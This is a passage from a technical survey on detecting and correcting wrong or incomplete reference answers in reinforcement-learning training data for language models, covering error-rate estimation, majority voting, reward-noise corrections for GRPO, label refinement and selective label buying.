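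Accepting any match keeps hard questions from being discarded. A question that the model solves one time in ten has only a 10% chance of passing on a single attempt but an 89% chance over all 21. Accepting any match also makes a wrong key more likely to pass. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key in 5% of its attempts, the key has a 66% chance of passing. If the model is guessing among four options on a multiple-choice question, almost any key will pass. The wrong keys that pass are therefore mostly ones that the model can produce, the active kind that does more harm in training.

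The questions on which a model's answers never match the reference also include some with correct references. Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are wrong, and a model disagrees with 95% of the wrong ones and, because it makes mistakes, 20% of the right ones. It then disagrees with 95 wrong references and 180 right ones.

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reference | 720 | 180 | 900 |
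| Wrong reference | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

The model flags 27.5% of the questions, but only 95 of those 275 references, about a third, are wrong. The flagged share is therefore almost three times the actual error rate. Deleting the flagged questions would leave only 5 wrong references in 725, but it would also remove a fifth of the good questions, mainly hard ones that the model could not solve and from which a policy might have learned the most.

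The formula for imperfect experts also works for models. If a model disagrees with 27.5% of all references, and the developer knows that it disagrees with 20% of right references and 95% of wrong ones, the share of wrong references is (27.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 10%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the rate for right references. It becomes 15.6% if the developer believes that rate is 15%, and 3.6% if the developer believes it is 25%. Measuring the model's accuracy on another dataset is not enough, because a five-point difference in difficulty would cause errors this large.

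### Checking both groups by hand

Instead of guessing at the model's accuracy, the developer can have experts check a random sample of the flagged questions and another of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then

p̂ = w₁p̂₁ + w₂p̂₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of the dataset and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the error rates that the experts find in them. With 100 questions from each group in the example, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 for 200 questions drawn from the whole dataset. The model's mistakes no longer bias the result. They only make the sorting less useful.

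*TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, and estimates how accurate its labels are. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test clips, and the labels for these clips matched a human listener's judgment 99.3% of the time. For the 37.7% where the sources disagreed, the labels matched 93.5% of the time. The weighted average is 97.1%, so about 2.9% of the labels are probably wrong.

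One person listened to 197 clips, so the 99.3% must come from one wrong label in roughly 140. The true error rate could still be up to almost 4% among the clips where the sources agreed, which are most of the data. Three of the listener's judgments contradicted all seven labelers, and on a second listen the labelers turned out to be correct. With so few errors, three mistaken judgments could have changed the estimate considerably.

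### How often the same answer comes back

The consistency of a model's answers is a signal that is even easier to obtain. If a model gives the same answer in 60 of 64 attempts at a question, that answer is probably right, and a reference that contradicts it is suspect. The best measurements of this signal come from work on test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on questions without references and treats its own most common answer as the reference.

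Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 answers per question and compared how often each answer appeared with whether it was correct. On 933 problems from the AIME competition, answers that appeared 45 times or more were mostly right and those that appeared five times or fewer were mostly wrong. In between, frequency was a poor guide. Yu and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If x is the share of samples that give an answer,

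odds(correct | x) = (π_c / π_i) × (p(x | correct) / p(x | incorrect))

where π_c and π_i are the overall shares of correct and incorrect answers. At middling frequencies, correct and incorrect answers are about equally common, so the last ratio is close to 1 and x carries little information.

The ratio of correct to incorrect answers matters as much for finding wrong references. Suppose correct answers are 20 times as likely as incorrect ones to have a certain frequency. If half of all answers are correct, an answer with that frequency is right 95% of the time. If only a tenth are correct, it is right 69% of the time. A threshold that works on school mathematics will therefore flag many correct references as wrong on a harder set. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose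 sharply with difficulty.

Even when a vote is reliable, its disagreement with a reference is weaker evidence of an error in the reference than it seems. Suppose the vote and the references are each right on 95% of questions, with independent errors. The vote is then right and the reference wrong on about 4.75% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 4.75%, so when the two conflict, each is equally likely to be wrong. A vote is useful for finding wrong references only where it is more accurate than they are, and experts write references for hard questions partly because models are less accurate than experts there.

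Sampling more answers does not solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model may prefer a wrong answer, or it may prefer the right one and the sample may happen to miss this. For questions with two possible answers, where the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m samples differs from the model's true preference is at most

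exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

which shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is 60%, a vote of 15 is right 79% of the time and a vote of 63 about 95%. But if ρ is 40%, the same increase makes the vote wrong 95% of the time instead of 79%. More samples only make the model's preference clearer, whatever it is. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong but decisive preference looks just like a reliable one, and that nobody can generally tell them apart without outside evidence.

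The two-answer case is somewhat pessimistic for open-ended questions, where the correct answer can win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. It still describes the dangerous questions well, because on those the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

Liao and colleagues bring in outside evidence by having a second model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. Solutions whose answer matches the program's output get more votes. Training on these weighted votes instead of plain ones raised a small Qwen mathematics model's score from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. The larger gain on AIME fits the finding that plain votes fail more often on hard questions. A developer could use such programs to check suspicious references, but only where a calculation settles the answer. A program can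 also repeat an error in the reference if the model that wrote the program misread the question in the same way.

### Asking several models

Answers from different models aren't fully independent evidence either, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had little else in common.

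*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Correlated errors between models greatly increase false alarms. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions would agree on the same wrong answer for about 1.3% of questions if their errors were independent. But if the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same option in 60% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer for 6%. If 2% of a dataset's references are wrong, most of the references that both models reject in favor of the same answer would then be correct.

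Wrong references may cause some of the measured correlation. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real errors and wrong references account for more of their apparent ones. Kim and colleagues treat the references as correct, so their figures can't separate these cases from real shared errors. Checking by hand the questions on which the most accurate models share a "wrong" answer would separate them, and would also be an efficient way to find wrong references.

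### Models of annotator disagreement

When several people have answered every question, their disagreements contain information about how reliable each of them is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* names Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, as a seminal one in this line of work. The model assumes that each item i has one true class Tᵢ. Each annotator j has a table of error rates, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the probability of writing class l when the truth is k. If πₖ is the share of items in class k and lᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i, then

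P(Tᵢ = k | labels) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ)

The error rates are unknown at the start, so the procedure takes majority votes as provisional truth and estimates each annotator's table of error rates from them. It then uses these tables to recalculate how probable each class is for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The estimated share of wrong references is the average probability that an item's true class differs from its stored label.

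This works well for sorting photographs into ten classes, but it needs several labels per item, and most reinforcement learning datasets store one answer from one source. It also needs classes that mean the same thing throughout the dataset. The tables can record an annotator's habit of confusing cats with foxes, but there is no comparable habit of confusing 12 with 10 across unrelated problems. Yang and colleagues reject similar methods for RLVR because wrong answers there form an open set without clear boundaries between classes.

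A simpler version can handle open-ended answers. It gives each annotator a single accuracy and spreads that annotator's errors evenly over the plausible wrong answers. For example, a question might have ten plausible wrong answers, a reference written by someone who is right 95% of the time, and answers from two models that are each right 80% of the time. If both models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the probability that they are right is 89% when their errors are independent, because two separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer. If the second model always copies the first, the probability is 17%.

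Real pairs of models lie somewhere between these cases, and the calculation depends heavily on where. People who learned the same rule of thumb are not independent either. Disagreement models can find isolated slips, but they miss errors that most annotators share. If most annotators count pages 20 through 50 as 30 pages, a disagreement model will conclude that 30 is correct and mark down the careful annotators who wrote 31. If all of them write 30, there is no disagreement to analyze.

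### Finding label errors with a classifier

Confident learning needs only one label per item. A developer trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict class probabilities for the rest. For each class, the developer averages the probability the classifier gives that class on items carrying its label. An item labeled "cat" counts as a likely dog if its probability of being a dog exceeds the average for items labeled "dog". The developer then counts the items for each combination of stored label and likely true class. The estimated error rate is the share of counted items whose stored label and likely true class differ.

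The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the item. For example, cats would have to be mislabeled as dogs equally often whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. The method also treats the classifier's confident errors as label errors, so it confuses difficult items with mislabeled ones, as in the Bayes example.

*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) repairs image test sets by combining Cleanlab, a program that uses confident learning, with several models that can describe images. It estimates each method's accuracy from a dataset's first 100 images, which represent the rest only if the files are in no particular order. The models' votes can assign several classes to one image, which catches incomplete labels that a single-class method would miss. This voting could suit questions with a short list of valid answers, but the votes can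 cover every possibility only when the list of classes is fixed.

Each step of these methods is hard to apply to free-form answers. The class "12", for example, has no meaningful average probability, because 12 is correct for one question and absurd for another. A developer can reduce the task to two classes by asking a model whether each reference is right, but the model then has to solve the question, so its mistakes on hard questions affect the estimate again.

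The timing of the check also matters, because a classifier that has learned a wrong label predicts that label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates from image classifiers that had already fitted their wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, estimates based on the classifier's predictions were 0% to 6% of the true rate. The paper's own method uses the change each example would make to the model to judge whether the example would fit better under its nearest other class. Its estimates were 54% to 96% of the true rate, so a dataset with 20% wrong labels would appear to have about 11% to 19%.

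The method has no direct equivalent for open-ended answers, which have no "nearest other class". Prediction-based estimates probably fail for these answers too, because a policy that has matched a wrong reference over several passes will give that answer consistently, which makes the dataset look cleaner than it is. A developer who wants to use a model's answers to look for errors should therefore collect those answers before training, or from a model that has never trained on those references.

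## Whether training can correct for wrong references

A developer who knows roughly how many references are wrong can pay experts to fix them or try to make training compensate. Researchers have tried adjusting the rewards, replacing suspect references during training, and removing or buying labels for selected questions. Adjusting the rewards has the neatest mathematics but has helped least with wrong references.

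### Inverting the error rates

Let ρ₀ be the false positive rate, ρ₁ the false negative rate and R the true reward, 1 or 0. The observed reward then averages

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R + ρ₀

Cai and colleagues solve this for R, which gives what they call the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer gets 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the rest, which averages 1. An incorrect answer gets 1.29 in 10% of cases and −0.14 in the rest, which averages 0. The denominator is Youden's index J, so the corrected rewards become extreme when J is small. With ρ₀ = 0.4 and ρ₁ = 0.5, they are +6 and −4, which makes single updates very noisy.

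The forward correction avoids this division. It multiplies each rollout's update by ρ₁, the false negative rate, if the verifier accepted the rollout and by ρ₁ − 1 if the verifier rejected it. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so they average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for an incorrect one. Training thus makes incorrect answers less likely and correct answers more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. The method needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

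But the forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ₁. Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the average update, because an equal push on all of a policy's answers cancels out. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, where groups are small and the algorithm limits each update. The cancellation would explain why the forward correction's scores barely changed when they deliberately supplied wrong error rates. The backward correction did worse the more they overestimated the rates.

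So under random noise, the uncorrected reward already pushes training in the right direction whenever J is positive, as Rad and colleagues' equation also implies. Both corrections mainly change how strongly it does so.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

If a correction turns every reward r into a × r + b, with a positive, the group's mean becomes a × mean + b and its standard deviation becomes a × std. GRPO's advantage is then

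(a × r_i + b − a × mean − b) / (a × std) = (r_i − mean) / std

which is the advantage without the correction. In the cube example with 12 as the reference, the corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The advantages come out at +0.77 and −1.29, exactly as before.

Cai and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by not standardizing within the group. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the other rollouts' corrected rewards and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights unchanged. Without standardization, the forward correction gives all eight rollouts a weight of −0.8 when none matches the reference, whereas GRPO ignores such a group. The resulting updates cancel on average over many samples but not within a single group, so a wrong reference that no rollout matches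 now adds noise to training.

The table shows Cai and colleagues' results with a real rule-based verifier, averaged over six mathematics tests. In the runs with appeals, a small language model rechecked answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based rewards | Rules plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
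| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat uncorrected rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models, but the corrected runs also dropped the group standardization. An uncorrected run without standardization would show which change helped.

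Another of their experiments made the verifier's errors depend on the format of the answer, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 5% or 45%. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. A correction that only restores the size of the updates would probably not turn a loss into a gain of 11 points. The test is also easier than training on wrong references, because J was 0.35 even in the worst format, so correct answers still earned the reward more often than incorrect ones.

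### Correcting the standard deviation

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backward correction but changes what GRPO divides by. It starts with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For this variant, the correction amounts to multiplying by 1/J, which is 1.43 when the two error rates are 10% and 20%, and 10 when they are 40% and 50%. On average this restores the clean update. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

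For GRPO itself they estimate the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. If V is the variance of the corrected rewards in a group and m is their mean, the estimated clean variance is

Z = V − (m × ρ₁(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − m) × ρ₀(1 − ρ₀)) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)²

The subtracted term is the variance that the noise added. With the same error rates of 10% and 20%, and a question that the policy answers correctly half of the time, V averages 0.505 and Z averages 0.25, the variance of a fair coin. Dividing by √Z instead of √V makes the advantages 1.4 times as large, or 2.1 times as large if the policy is right 90% of the time. The method therefore restores some of the weight that noise takes away from the last remaining mistakes. With few rollouts, Z is a rough estimate and can even be negative, so El Mansouri and colleagues set a minimum value for it.

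They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one test, they reversed the rewards at random. In the others, they scored answers with reward models, which are language models trained for that purpose, instead of comparing the answers with a reference.

| Source of the rewards | No correction | Backward correction only | Backward correction and √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
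| Random flips, 20% false positives and 10% false negatives | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Nvidia's AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Training on clean rewards reached 78.4%. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, GRPO cancels the backward correction, so the first two columns describe the same method, and the difference between them, up to 3.7 points, measures how much single runs vary. They instead take the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as confirmation that the backward correction needs the new standard deviation. The gains in the last column are 2.2 to 2.8 points, so three single runs are not strong evidence, although all three show a gain.

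The Dr. GRPO results cover more models and noise levels, and the correction helped every time. With random error rates of 20% and 30%, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above its clean score of 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. But the corrected update is meant to equal the clean one on average, so a poorly chosen learning rate in the clean run is an equally likely explanation. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of incorrect programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

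### Five algorithms on wrong references

Neither method's main tests used wrong references. Zhu and Kang compared plain GRPO with five alternatives on their filtered mathematics data, with half of the references wrong.

| Algorithm | How it differs from GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Does not divide by the group's standard deviation |
| TIS (truncated importance sampling) | Reweights rollouts for differences between the copy of the model that wrote them and the copy in training, up to a cap |
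| DAPO | Discards groups whose rewards are all equal and allows larger increases in a token's probability than decreases |
| SAPO | Replaces the fixed limit on each update with an adaptive one |
| Forward correction | Uses the weights described above, with the true error rates supplied |

All five algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean references. None beat GRPO trained on the same faulty references by more than two points on every test, and none solved more questions when allowed several attempts. The two-point criterion is strict, since an algorithm could help on some tests and still fail it. Zhu and Kang did not test the backward correction or *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They do not state in the main text whether they kept GRPO's standardization when they applied the forward correction. If they did, the correction could have had almost no effect.

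The forward correction did no better on human errors. Models trained with it on the uncorrected BIRD pairs scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected pairs, while models trained with plain GRPO scored 5.7 to 12.1 points below. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the forward correction than without it.

Correcting rewards with error rates for a whole dataset cannot repair an individual wrong reference, as the cube example shows. In the earlier dataset, 20% of references are wrong, the average J is 0.74, ρ₀ is 6% and ρ₁ is 20%. If the cube's reference is 10, the backward correction changes the reward for answering 10 from 1 to 1.27 and the reward for answering 12 from 0 to −0.08. The policy still learns the wrong answer, and the correction widens the gap between the two rewards by about a third.

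The formula does work with the cube's own error rates of 67% and 100%, which make the denominator −0.67. An answer of 10 then gets −0.5 and every other answer gets +1, so correct answers average 1 and incorrect ones average 0, as they should. But anyone who knew those rates would know that the reference was wrong and could replace it. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 1, and El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by question to future work.

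The other algorithms fail for related reasons. DAPO discards groups in which no rollout matches the reference, but those groups did little harm. It keeps groups in which some rollouts match a wrong reference, and these then make up a larger share of the remaining data. Limiting the size of each update slows learning from wrong references, but it also slows learning from correct ones, and a wrong reference still moves the model in the same direction on every pass.

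### Replacing references while training runs

When nobody knows which references are wrong, the policy's own answers may help identify them. Early in training, the policy's accuracy on wrongly labeled questions rises before it starts to fit the wrong references. Online Label Refinement, a method by Yang and colleagues, tries to use the answers from that early phase.

After a few ordinary passes over the data, the method finds the policy's most common answer to each question. It uses that answer in place of the stored reference if two conditions hold:

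- The answer's share of the rollouts has been rising. The method fits a straight line to the share of the most common answer in each pass and requires a slope above a threshold, which worked best at 0.05 per pass.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has most often come first in earlier passes.

Suppose the cube's reference is 10, but the policy's most common answer is 12 in each of five passes, appearing in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the eight rollouts. The fitted slope of 12's share of the rollouts is 0.075 per pass, so the method uses 12 as the reference for the next pass. It checks again on each pass and returns to the stored answer if either condition fails.

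The table shows how many points the method added to Qwen3-4B's scores after training on 800 questions.

| Wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | +5.8 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| 30% | +5.7 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +5.9 |
| 50% | +8.8 | +6.4 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| 70% | +2.1 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +8.1 |
| 90% | +1.2 | +3.4 | +5.4 | +0.7 |

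All twenty changes are gains, which would be very unlikely if the method did nothing. However, the gain with active references falls from 5.8 points to 1.7 and then rises to 6.4. Nothing about the method explains this variation, so chance probably accounts for some of it. The best-supported result is for 50% inactive references, where the score rose by at least six points on each of the six mathematics tests. With 4,000 questions, the method also added 3.6 points in mathematics with active references and 5.6 with inactive ones.

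Yang and colleagues checked the replacements in the run where half of the references were wrong and active. The method replaced more than 40% of the correct references and more than 40% of the wrong ones. The policy's answer was right more than 90% of the time on the questions the method selected and less than 70% of the time on the others. Dropping either selection condition lowered selection accuracy by about 20 points. The method added negligible computing time.

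They also tried ignoring the references and training on majority answers. With half of the references wrong and active, this scored 36.9% in mathematics, against 41.9% for the refinement method. In the other subjects it scored 57.7%, against 53.9%, so a developer would have done better there to discard these references than to repair some of them.

### Confident wrong majorities

The refinement rule assumes that an answer whose share keeps rising is probably correct, but training on a wrong reference also raises that answer's share. If the cube's reference is 10 and the policy matches it often enough, 10 becomes the most common answer, its share rises, and it stays the most common from pass to pass. This meets both of the rule's conditions, so the method keeps 10 as the reference.

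Yang and colleagues' test may understate this risk because the active references could change between passes. Zhu and Kang's mathematics set, built from the untrained model's most common wrong answers, would be a harder test.

The rule can also miss wrong references that look easy to catch. If the policy answers 12 in seven of eight rollouts on every pass, the slope is zero and the wrong reference, 10, stays in place. Each time the eighth rollout answers 10, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

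In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority answers, with no references to correct them. Performance improved at first and then fell sharply. Before each fall, the share of correct majority answers had been shrinking as training reinforced the mistakes. Performance stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to leave out every question with a wrong majority.

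### Removing suspect questions

A developer can also delete questions instead of replacing their references. Mistral did this for Magistral, a reasoning model it released in 2025, by discarding problems on which most of the model's attempts gave the same answer and that answer differed from the reference.

Such a filter uses the same evidence as Online Label Refinement, but its mistakes do less harm. If the majority is wrong and the reference is right, deleting the question loses only that question. Replacing the reference creates an active wrong reference, because the policy already gives that answer more often than any other. The stable runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment support deletion, although the researchers knew which majorities were wrong, and a filter can only estimate this.

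The standard filter for wrong labels in image classification does not work here. It keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels first. When Yang and colleagues tried it with half of the references wrong and active, the mathematics score fell to 18.1%, below the untrained model's 24.8%. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the filter kept questions from which the model could learn little. A penalty on overconfident predictions, another standard remedy, added 1.1 points in mathematics and 7.1 in other subjects.

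### Buying labels for selected questions

Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, starts with no references and can obtain the true answer to 20% of the questions. It tries to choose the questions whose true answers would change training most.

They measure this by computing the group's advantages twice, once with the true answer as the reference and once with the majority answer, and taking the distance between the two lists. Suppose four of eight rollouts answer 10, three answer 12 and one answers 7. With the correct answer, 12, as the reference, the rollouts that answered 12 get +1.29 and the others get −0.77. With the majority answer, 10, as the reference, the rollouts that answered 10 get +1 and the others get −1. The distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If no rollout had been correct, the true answer would give every rollout an advantage of 0, and the distance would be only 2.8.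 Labels are thus most valuable for questions where the policy often finds the right answer but a wrong answer is more common.

CARE has to buy the answer to a question before it can measure the distance, so it trains two small classifiers on the answers bought so far, using signals such as the length of the rollouts and the spread of their answers. One picks the questions whose majority answers look most reliable, and CARE trains the model on those answers. The other estimates the distance for the remaining questions, and CARE buys answers for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest. In the best setting for the 4B model, it uses the majority answer for 25% of questions and drops about 55%.

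| Model | Majority answers only | Random 20% bought, majorities elsewhere | CARE, 20% bought | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Obtaining true answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because the wrong majority answers for the other four fifths remained. Training on the obtained answers alone worked better than mixing them with majority answers. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on majority answers and training on true answers. On the smallest model, obtaining 40% of the true answers was enough to match full supervision. Dropping questions also shortened each training step by 21%.

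El Mansouri and colleagues' method also needs trusted answers. They set aside 20% of the training questions, 1,494 in the case of GSM8K, to estimate the two error rates. The two experiments are not comparable in other respects, but the same number of trusted answers seems better used for training the policy than for measuring how often a reward is wrong. The time needed to check answers depends on the subject. The developers of Terminal-Bench spent three hours reviewing each task. At that rate, a fifth of 10,000 questions would take 6,000 hours, though a short mathematics problem would take far less time.

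CARE also treats every purchased answer as correct. The distance is large whenever the purchased answer differs from a strong majority, whichever is wrong. An annotator's mistake on a question that the policy answers well would therefore look like an especially useful correction, and the classifiers would learn to select more questions like it. Getting a second opinion on purchased answers that contradict a strong majority would be a cheap safeguard.

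### Accepting several answers

Incomplete references are simpler to correct for, by storing every valid answer and rewarding a match with any of them. Li and colleagues reward a recommendation if any human suggested it, and they explain why this might work better with GRPO than a graded reward.

If an answer's reward is the share of people who gave it, GRPO's normalization can cancel the difference between a rare answer and a unanimous one. Suppose 40 people answered a request and only one of eight rollouts includes a title that any of them named. That rollout earns 1/40 if one person named the title and 1 if all 40 did. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage is +2.65 in both cases. In one run with graded rewards, training became unstable after about 850 steps. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, the nonzero standard deviations differ by a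 factor of at most 1.51.

Accepting every person's titles sometimes saved a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues trained three models until neither method improved. The largest model reached its best score in 48 GPU-hours with this method, against 117 with the usual one, and the final scores were nearly equal. On ProtoQA, a set of questions each answered by about 100 people, the share of human answers found in the model's top ten rose by 3.7 points after 250 steps.

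These data contained several human answers to most requests. If a dataset has only one reference per question, a person or a model has to supply the others, and every invalid answer on the list becomes a false positive. The risk is greatest when the policy already gives that invalid answer. If the list for the square root example contains 12, −12 and, by mistake, 14, a policy that never answers 14 is unaffected, but one that sometimes does will get the same reward for 14 as for 12.
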